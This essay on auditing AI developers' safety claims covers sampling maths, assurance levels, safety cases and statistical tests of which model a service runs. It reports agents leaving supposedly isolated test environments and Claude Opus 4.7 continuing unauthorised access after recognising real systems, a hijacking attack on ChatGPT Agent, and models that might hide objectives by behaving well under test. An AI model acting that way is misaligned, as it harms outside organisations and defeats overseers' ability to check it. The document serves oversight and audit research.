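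The same post praised OpenAI for seemingly having kept its models' reasoning out of training, but OpenAI later found that it had made a similar mistake. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI built a system to detect this kind of training, ran it on past training runs, and found that AI graders had been able to see the reasoning of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (records of the model's attempts at a task). Well-informed outsiders had credited OpenAI with a precaution that had partly failed, and only an internal check revealed the failure.

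OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably had little effect. Graders gave similar scores with and without access to the reasoning, and a measure of how easily people can monitor the models stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood Research mostly agrees and says this evidence removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. It still worries that a grader might have marked a model down only on the few occasions when the model mentioned wanting power, which neither test would necessarily have detected. It estimates the chance that the training suppressed such statements at perhaps 3%, and notes that its judgement depends on trusting OpenAI, because the company did not share all its evidence.

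### Isolated tests that were not isolated

Isolation is also a safeguard. When developers test a model's ability to attack computer systems, they often leave out the released product's filters so they can measure everything the model can do. This is safe only if the test machines cannot reach real systems.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left a test environment meant to be isolated and gained access to the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company traced it to its own agents on 20 July. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported the same month that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had been wrong about what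 its agents could reach, and its monitoring did not lead it to correct the error before an outside organisation was affected.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the disclosure led the company to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines had live access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. Anthropic had also deliberately run the models without the classifiers and monitoring used in its released products.

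The instructions and the network were unsafe together. Telling a model that everything around it is simulated is reasonable on a sealed network, but on an open one it gives the model a reason to treat real computers as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks Claude might have acted differently if the prompt had told it that it was online.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in the logs for about three months. Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting its review. It had not validated every internet connection before testing or monitored the logs in real time, and it acknowledges that both would have helped. Reading a random sample of transcripts probably wouldn't have been enough, because only six of the 141,006 runs were affected and a sample of 1,000 would have had only about a 4% chance of including one. Testing whether the machines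 could connect to the internet would have been far more efficient. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the activity.

In its July account, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. That fits the missing isolation, which was plainly a mistake, but it slightly understates the models' part. In all four runs involving Claude Opus 4.7, the model recognised that the system was real and continued anyway. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that the models had shown recklessness and a tendency to disregard or misinterpret evidence that they were on the real internet. It considered these cases more serious than similar behaviour reported in its earlier system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The models' training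 was therefore a second safeguard that worked less well than it should have.

### Disputed and changed promises

Establishing that a company broke a promise can be hard, because the company may interpret the promise differently. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out its safety commitments. The system card says that this activated the associated safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project said the framework also required safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

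OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. According to Gallagher, OpenAI said those extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it says it has no robust way to evaluate. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, did not find the wording ambiguous. The dispute is mainly about what the framework required, so even a complete inspection of OpenAI's servers wouldn't have settled it. The issue came up again after the Hugging Face incident, when Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards for large-scale internal use.

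Gallagher describes two other disputes. In one, xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying any model with a dishonesty rate above 50% on the MASK benchmark. A week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for programming. If the published framework contained no such exception, this is the closest of these cases to a clearly broken promise.

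The other dispute is about which model Google was serving. In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Under its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said that Google had done additional safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers from this that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which is plausible, but the timing doesn't prove it. Customers could not confirm which model had answered.

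These allegations come from an advocacy group, but they still help show where disagreements arise, because each company defended itself by narrowing the scope of a promise or by saying that earlier work already met it.

A company can also change its promise. In February 2026, Anthropic openly replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a version that dropped the commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. A customer who had chosen Claude because of the older policy would have lost that assurance without any change to the software. An auditor would therefore need to record which version of the policy a product was supposed to meet.

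### Scoring companies on public evidence

Several research groups have tried to check companies' promises by reading what the companies publish. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight voluntary commitments they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole group discussed the disagreements.

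The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%, although Apple had joined only about five months before the cutoff at the end of 2024. Scores were especially low on the commitment to protect model weights, on which 11 of the 16 companies got zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The higher figure can't be right, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators, which limits the average to 20.8%.

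A zero on this scale means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate evidence of the measure in documents the companies themselves had published. The company might lack the measure, keep it secret, or have described it on a page the researchers missed. Secrecy is reasonable for some security measures, and only one of the eight commitments included a promise to report publicly. The commitment may also be irrelevant to the company, since some signatories largely do not develop their own models.

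The zeros could be misleading. Suppose 80% of companies protect their weights properly, but only 30% of those publish evidence of it. Then 76% would score zero, and nearly three-quarters of those would have the protection. If only 20% of companies had it and the same share of those published evidence, 94% would score zero, and only about 15% of those would have it. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the industry is secretive or careless unless we know how often companies with good security publish evidence of it.

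High scores also need careful interpretation. The average for the commitment on watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated content was 92.2%, but half of the companies met the requirement automatically because they didn't make audio or visual models. The eight that did averaged 83.9%. A company could also earn a point by publishing suitable evidence, without an outsider confirming that the measure works. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, but they note that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They scored model-specific indicators on each company's flagship model, so they could have missed weaker safeguards in its other models.

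The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other companies. They may take more precautions or simply publish more, and the study cannot separate the two, so the scores are better evidence of how much companies tell the public than of how safe their products are. Some companies could probably tell the public more without helping attackers, since at least one company published adequate evidence for each of the three indicators on protecting model weights.

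## Audits with access to the inside of a company

Wang and colleagues had only the companies' published documents, so they couldn't tell a secretive company from a careless one. An auditor who can read developer B's release records and question its engineers can often tell the difference. This kind of audit takes far more work than reading published documents, and it still depends partly on B's honesty, because B supplies most of the evidence.

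### An audit of B's classifier

Suppose B announces that it has adopted A's classifier, and a hospital group that uses B's product wants an independent auditor to check this. Brundage and colleagues recommend most of the methods described here.

The auditor first restates the announcement as a claim that evidence could refute, such as "Since 1 March, every answer that B sent to a customer has passed through version 2 of the classifier, which blocks any score above 0.5, unless the account is on the list of vetted users." Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they have any results, so that they can't adjust the criteria afterwards. They also want auditors to be free to widen the audit's scope, since a company that sets a narrow scope can pass while its worst risks go unexamined.

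The auditor then asks for B's release checklist, the hash of the classifier file, the threshold at each place where B offers the model, the history of changes, and the list of exempt accounts. The auditor should take the settings from the machines that serve customers, because they may have drifted from what B's documents say. If B refuses to hand over a record without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor count the refusal against B (an "adverse inference").

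B's test results need checking too. If B reports that its filters stopped 93% of 2,000 dangerous answers, the auditor can draw 400 of those answers at random, run them through the filters again and compare the results one by one. Matching results are good evidence that B ran the test as it described. They don't show that the test was fair, so the auditor also needs dangerous answers that B has never seen. B would have to agree not to keep these or train on them, and the auditor can plant distinctive text in them to help detect whether B did either anyway.

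These checks provide little evidence about the model customers use if B tested one checkpoint and serves another. An auditor with access to a production server can hash the weights file there and compare the result with the tested file's hash, or compare the two models' answers statistically.

The auditor then checks live traffic. The sample has to come from a list of all the answers B sent out, such as its billing records. The classifier's own log contains only answers the classifier scored, so coverage in a sample from it would look perfect even if half of B's traffic bypassed the classifier. For each sampled answer, the auditor looks for a score, the classifier's version and what the software did next. These checks do not require the text of the conversation, which eases the privacy problem, but the auditor would need some text to judge whether the scores are sensible.

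Interviews can reveal practices that nobody wrote down. An engineer might mention that the night team switches the classifier to record-only mode when it slows the product, or that a sales manager can add accounts to the exempt list. The auditor should choose whom to interview and speak with them without their managers present.

Finally, the auditor states a conclusion and when it expires. For B, it might read: "During April, B's chat application, programming interface and cloud partner ran version 2 of the classifier at a threshold of 0.5. We found no unscored answers among 299 drawn at random from each of the three. We did not examine copies of the model in customers' own data centres. This conclusion expires on 31 July, or earlier if B changes the model, the classifier, the threshold or the routing." B can correct factual errors in the draft, and the auditor keeps a record of B's objections.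 Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditors have not yet agreed how large a change should trigger a new review. Financial auditors, by contrast, have thresholds for deciding when an error matters.

### How many answers to check

The figure of 299 comes from a short calculation. If the classifier misses a random share *f* of answers, the chance that one randomly chosen answer went through it is 1 − f, and the chance that all of *n* chosen answers did is (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one gap is therefore:

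P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

To raise P to 95%, *n* must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f), which is roughly 3 / f when f is small.

| Share of answers that bypass the classifier | Answers needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

An auditor who checks 299 answers and finds none that bypassed the classifier can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all answers do. If B sends out 100 million answers a year, that could still be nearly a million.

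The formula works only if the auditor draws at random from everything B serves. In the earlier example of B's five places, the classifier could not block 14% of requests, so 20 answers drawn from all of B's traffic would give a 95% chance of finding a gap. An auditor who drew 10,000 answers only from the chat application would find nothing, because that product had no gap. To have a 95% chance of finding a 1% gap in whichever place it occurs, the auditor needs 299 answers from each place, or 1,495 in total. B might also have left a sixth place off its list. The auditor could find the omission by comparing the list with invoices and records of B's chip use.

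Answers from one session are not independent either. When Anthropic's software misrouted requests in 2025, follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so an auditor might learn little more from 299 messages in one conversation than from a single message. The auditor also has to recognise a gap when a request hits one. An outside auditor who recognises a missing classifier only half the time needs 598 test requests to find a 1% gap.

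If B's logs are complete, a program can match every answer with a score, so the auditor can measure coverage without sampling. The result is only as reliable as the logs, which B's own software wrote.

### Four levels of assurance

The hospital group also needs to know how much confidence the auditor's conclusion deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. They attach "very high uncertainty" to their cost estimates.

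| Level | Length and access | Estimated cost | What auditors could find | What they could miss | Readiness, as predicted in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, with safeguards on and off; a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Achievable already |
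| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more; some access to model internals; samples of logs; safety documents; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to every model; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs; material misstatements | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampering in the hardware supply chain | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
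| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, an auditor could switch B's classifier on and off and measure the difference, but would have to take B's word that customers get the same classifier. AAL-2 auditors check that the system they examined is the one in use, so the audit of B described above is roughly AAL-2. They would probably catch an engineer who had raised the threshold without telling anyone, but they might well miss a scheme to write false scores into the logs, because at this level they assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

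Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. AAL-2 would suit failures like those Anthropic disclosed, which were mistakes. It is less suited to addressing the worry that B gains by claiming credit for a classifier it doesn't run. AAL-3 auditors would find most fraud of that kind. AAL-4 is meant for cases where even a hostile party has to believe the result, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

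### What completed reviews have found

METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has done several reviews with inside access. Its *Featured Research* page lists six partnerships with developers between October 2025 and August 2026. METR takes no payment for them, although companies have supplied access and model usage.

The earliest of these audits was METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model might secretly work against the company. Anthropic gave METR the report both with and without its redactions, and METR gathered more evidence in writing and in conversation. METR (2025) judged the redactions justified on balance. Readers still couldn't check the hidden passages, but they knew somebody outside Anthropic had read them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, covers a later model, Claude Opus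 4.6. METR again saw an unredacted version, found most of the evidence clearly presented, and asked for more analysis in places.

METR (2026) was much more critical in May, when it reviewed one section of a separate document, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the small sample and to the coarseness and framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". It added that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating all of it.

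METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate and that it would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It based its agreement on its own evaluations of the model and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The evaluations are the better reason, because a company that had automated its research might not announce it.

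METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but a reader who saw only that agreement would have missed how badly Anthropic's report supported it. METR published an updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) to cover the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, but it advised readers to use the original review. Publishing both versions is good practice because a company could otherwise fix the faults in a draft and appear never to have made them.

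Reviews of incidents are harder because the auditors can't prepare. Three researchers, two of them from METR, investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later extended this to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever they can, but this experience suggests that automation can introduce errors.

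Governments have also examined safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a government body, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Early access helped the center's staff understand how the system worked. They later found two security flaws, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. The testers then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI agent, and the resulting attack succeeded about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites. This is OpenAI's own account, but the company had little reason to invent flaws in its product.

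These reviews dealt with sabotage, automated research and security flaws. The hospital group wants to know whether a particular filter acts on every customer's request. That question is narrower and in some ways easier, but answering it requires access to production records, which reviewing a written risk report does not.

### Whether the predicted dates held

AAL-1 was already achievable when Brundage and colleagues proposed the levels. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting intellectual property and auditors standardised their methods.

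The closest attempt by then was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which appeared in May and assessed the risks from AI use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote that the companies gave it more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than developers had given in earlier outside evaluations. It tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

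An outside evaluator received considerably more access in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction. Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture remain off limits. A team auditing a filter on these terms would have to use records without customer data, if Anthropic had such records.

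This was the deepest of three tiers of access that Anthropic was developing for independent reviewers. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering them some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and training data. Their assignments differ:

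- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.
- Transluce will spend about six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models' internal computation, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

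In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) calls these projects worthwhile but well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. He points out that the engagements are short, that the assessors can't read the company's internal messages, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The last gap matters most for verifying safeguards, because a claim like B's is such a commitment.

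The terms also limit what auditors can learn from interviews. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo may speak to. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which is a useful protection. But under these terms, an auditor at B might never get to interview the engineer who knew about the record-only mode.

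By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had provided the access required for AAL-2, a few months late, but an audit also needs published conclusions. It is harder to assign a level to OpenAI's agreements, because some combine deep access with a narrow scope, and Brundage and colleagues assumed that the two would grow together. AAL-3 by early 2027 looks unlikely, because it requires white-box access to every model and the authority to examine anything, and Anthropic still withholds its models' architecture from METR. Brundage and colleagues made both of their later dates conditional on large investments starting soon.

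### Safety cases

A safety case sets out why a developer thinks its system is safe, which an auditor with deep access can fail to learn even after collecting thousands of documents. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries.

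One common format consists of claims, arguments and evidence. B's main claim might be that its product is very unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon. B would support it with smaller claims, for example that its filters stop 93% of dangerous answers, that they act on all public traffic, that vetted users are who they say they are, and that staff respond to alerts within an hour. Test results, logs and identity checks would be the evidence for these. B would also need an argument that the smaller claims together justify the main one. If the filters examine one conversation at a time, that argument fails for a user who spreads a project over ten conversations.

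This structure lets a reviewer challenge a particular step. If the auditor finds that the filters don't reach the cloud partner, everyone can work out which conclusions no longer follow. Missing steps are harder to notice, because the developer writes the case and may not think of every danger. METR pointed out one such gap when it objected that Anthropic had ignored a partial speed-up of AI research. At AAL-2, auditors would read the unredacted safety case and verify most or all of it.

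Developers could also use safety cases during training, before there is a product to audit. On 29 September 2026, two months after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published guidelines for safer reinforcement learning, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes. The guidelines rest on three kinds of protection:

- Alignment training. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, track whether models recognise that they are in a test, set limits on this that block further progress, and keep automated graders from seeing the models' reasoning.
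- Containment. Developers should attack their own isolated test environments with checkpoints from the latest training runs and close any gaps they find. They should also keep records of agents' activity in storage that nobody can overwrite.
- Monitoring. A live system should detect harmful actions, alert a person on call and automatically pause the run before harm results.

A safety case for a training run would argue that these protections are enough for that model at that stage. If taken seriously, it would allow a run to continue only while the argument held. OpenAI, however, called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complications. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply to models that staff or customers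 are already using. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubted whether the measures would be enough but thought that implementing them fully would be a very large improvement on current practice.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the safety cases the company had introduced and the safety review it required before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. The two bodies that may examine these decisions, an advisory group and a board committee, both belong to OpenAI. Transluce's assignment includes access to some safety case documents, so at least one outsider will be able to compare the arguments with the tests behind them.

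The rule against overwriting records may be the most useful of these measures to an auditor. Matching answers to scores proves little if someone can edit the logs. Write-once storage makes editing them much harder, but it doesn't prevent software from writing a false record.

### Claims about hidden objectives

Some safety cases depend on the claim that the model has no hidden objective, which auditors may be unable to check even with complete logs. Seth and Sankarapu argue that no behavioural test, however carefully designed, can establish that claim.

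The sampling formula helps to explain why. Answers bypass B's classifier at the same rate whether or not an auditor is looking, so a random sample will contain such answers in about their true proportion. But a model with a hidden objective might recognise tests and behave well in all of them. It could act on the objective in 1% of real conversations and in none of the auditor's. In that case *f* would be zero during the audit, and so would the chance of detection, however many tests the auditor ran.

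How much clean test results should lower an auditor's suspicion depends on how likely the tests were to expose a problem. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If such a model would pass every test, clean results leave the estimate at 5%. If each test independently had a 10% chance of exposing the objective, 30 clean results would reduce the estimate to about 0.2%. The auditor rarely has a good way of knowing which assumption is closer to the truth.

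Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access needed to verify a claim and the access an independent verifier can get. They rank access in five levels: observing behaviour, reading documents, partial access to the model's internals, full access to them, and access backed by a state. For each of 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, they compare the level it seems to rely on with the level outside evaluators could routinely get in 2024 and 2025. In all seven main cases, evaluators lacked the access to check at least one kind of claim. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing scheme, came closest because many of its claims can be broken down into specific tests.

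The rankings involve considerable judgement. A law may require a company to document its risk management without assuming that anyone can verify the absence of a hidden objective, and Seth and Sankarapu say they are measuring what a verifier could check, not what would satisfy a court. Their baseline also excludes one-off arrangements such as METR's access at Anthropic. That access narrows the gap at one company but doesn't change the argument about behavioural tests.

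As a remedy, they propose giving evaluators evidence from inside the model. They cite a study in which linear probes caught 95–99% of strategically deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even that false-alarm rate would make the probes hard to use on live traffic. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a million responses would include about 100 deceptive ones and produce about 10,000 false alarms, so only around 1% of alarms would be real. The researchers also set up the deception themselves, and a hidden objective that arose naturally might look different inside the model.

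Seth and Sankarapu work for Lexsi Labs, an interpretability company that could benefit if regulators required this sort of evidence. Their argument about behavioural tests should be judged on its logic, but their commercial interest is a reason to be careful about the remedy, especially since the best tools in AuditBench only varied the prompts, and those that worked inside the model did worse. Seth and Sankarapu concede that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap on its own.

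They also concede that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as limits on bias, robustness to specified changes in the input, and the presence of a capability. One working cyberattack proves that a model can carry out that attack. B's claim about the classifier is similarly narrow, since it concerns only whether the software scored an answer. The auditor can check that without knowing anything about the model's objectives.

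A broad claim can sometimes be replaced with several narrow ones. Apollo will assess four at OpenAI, quoted by thezvi: training did not reward models for subverting the company's controls, models do not subvert them under strong tests, models have not tried to during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind such subversion. Apollo can check the claim about training against training records, and the claim about internal use against logs. It could test the monitors by planting examples of subversive reasoning and counting how many they catch. Seth and Sankarapu's objection applies to the claim about strong tests, because a model that recognised the tests would pass them. Apollo's conclusions will therefore depend heavily on how well the evidence supports the other three claims.

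## Testing the served model from outside

An auditor needs a developer's permission, but anyone with an account can send requests to a product and study the answers. The hospital group could do this with developer B's product and, if it had a trustworthy copy of the model for comparison, learn something about which model was answering. It would learn much less about whether A's classifier was running.

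Most of the research is about identifying which model a company is running. Many companies sell access to open models such as Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone can download. A company can show customers the same model name but cut its costs by answering some requests with a smaller model, or with a quantized copy, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory.

### Comparing answers from two sources

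Models choose their words partly at random, so one model can give many different answers to the same prompt, and a tester has to compare large sets of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical question. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the probability that the service does. The test chooses between two hypotheses:

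H₀: P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x in the test

H₁: P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x) for at least one prompt

For an open model, the tester can get reference answers by running the published weights with the same settings as the service.

Gao and colleagues measure the difference between the two distributions with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It requires a score, k, for how similar two answers are. Theirs counts the positions at which both answers have the same character or token (a word or part of a word). For a single prompt, the squared discrepancy is:

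MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are two independent answers from the reference model, b and b′ are two from the service, and E means the average over all such pairs. If the distributions are the same, answers from different sources are as similar on average as answers from one source, and the result is zero.

Suppose the prompt asks for a colour. The reference model returns "blue" 70% of the time and "red" 30%, while the service returns each 50% of the time. Let k be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. The probability of a match is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 for two reference answers, 0.5 for two answers from the service, and 0.5 for one answer from each. The squared discrepancy is therefore 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08.

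With a limited number of answers, the estimate will rarely be exactly zero even if the service is honest. A permutation test shows how large it could be by chance:

1. Collect answers to the same prompts from the reference model and the service, and calculate MMD² between the two sets.
2. Put all the answers into one pool and remove the labels showing where each came from.
3. Shuffle the pool, divide it into two sets of the original sizes, and calculate MMD² again.
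4. Repeat the shuffle many times, for example 1,000.
5. Find the share of shuffled values that are at least as large as the original value. This share is the p-value. If it is below a limit chosen in advance, often 5%, reject H₀.

If the service and the reference have the same output distribution, the labels showing which source produced each sample are arbitrary, so the value computed with the original labels should look like a typical shuffled one. If only 12 of 1,000 shuffles matched or exceeded it, the p-value would be 1.2%, below the 5% threshold, and the tester would conclude that the service differs from the reference. A service that matches the reference would still fail about 5% of the time, and one that differs could pass if the test had too little statistical power.

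### Commercial services in 2024

In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models, though results varied a lot between models. It always detected a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1 8B, but detected an 8-bit copy only 8% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate. It also had more than a 50% chance of detecting further training on as few as 1,000 examples, which is relevant to safety because further training can weaken a model's refusals.

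Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints from the summer of 2024, where an endpoint is one model offered by one company. Nine companies offered four Llama models between them. Eleven endpoints, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four, differed from both the full-precision and half-precision versions of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1.

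The test could not show why an endpoint differed. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B had about the same MMD from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a completely different model. But Perplexity's answers seemed less varied than the reference model's, which a change in settings could cause. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no company saw the results before publication. The companies have since replaced most of these models, so the figure of 11 in 31 is now mainly of historical interest.

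### How mixing hides a substitution

A year later, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, examined what happens when a provider tries to avoid detection. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, began with several simpler checks, which mostly failed against quantized models:

- Text classifiers. They trained classifiers to distinguish an original model's answers from those of its quantized copy. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the same as tossing a coin. Earlier researchers had reached about 98% with this kind of classifier when the models were unrelated.
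- Asking the model. Models often gave their family name and developer correctly, but fewer than 5% of direct questions about their size or quantization got a reliable answer. A system prompt claiming that the model was Llama made the answers much less accurate.
- Benchmarks. On a general knowledge test, Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% and its quantized copy scored 77.8%.
- Exact matching. With random choice switched off, none of 100 answers from commercial services matched those from a local copy word for word, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

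MMD did better, but only when the provider replaced a large share of the answers. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from their 8-bit copies. When the copies supplied 20% of the answers, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate, so it was no more likely to flag the mixed service than an honest one.

The definition of MMD explains much of this. Each answer can be written as a list of numbers, called features, such that multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives k. For the score that counts matching characters, the list has an entry for every possible character at every position, which is 1 if that character is there and 0 otherwise. Let μ_P be the average list for the named model and μ_Q the average for the substitute. The squared discrepancy is then the squared distance between the averages:

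MMD²(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖²

Now suppose a service takes a share *s* of its answers from the substitute and the rest from the named model. The average for this mixture, M, is:

μ_M = (1 − s)μ_P + sμ_Q

Subtracting it from the named model's average gives:

μ_P − μ_M = s(μ_P − μ_Q)

Squaring the length of both sides gives:

MMD²(P, M) = s² × MMD²(P, Q)

At s = 0.2, MMD² is only 4% of its full value. In the colour example, the mixed service would output "blue" 66% of the time, compared with 70% for the reference model, and MMD² would fall from 0.08 to 0.0032.

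The random error in the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of answers, so a tester can compensate by collecting more. The table assumes that 250 answers are enough to detect a complete substitution.

| Share of answers from the substitute | MMD² as a share of its full value | Answers needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 250 |
| 50% | 25% | 1,000 |
| 20% | 4% | 6,250 |
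| 10% | 1% | 25,000 |
| 5% | 0.25% | 100,000 |

At 2024 prices, 25,000 short answers would have cost less than about $100. The main obstacle is that a test this sensitive would also flag harmless differences. Cai and colleagues note that MMD can be quite large even when a reputable provider serves the right model, because the provider's software runs the model differently.

### What token probabilities add

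Some services also return the probability that the model gave to each token it chose. A tester with a copy of the model can calculate probabilities for the same tokens and compare them, which is far more informative than comparing words. Two versions of a model may both write "blue", but one might have given it a probability of 70% and the other 64%. Cai and colleagues found this the strongest of the software methods and say it can reveal quantization and minor version changes.

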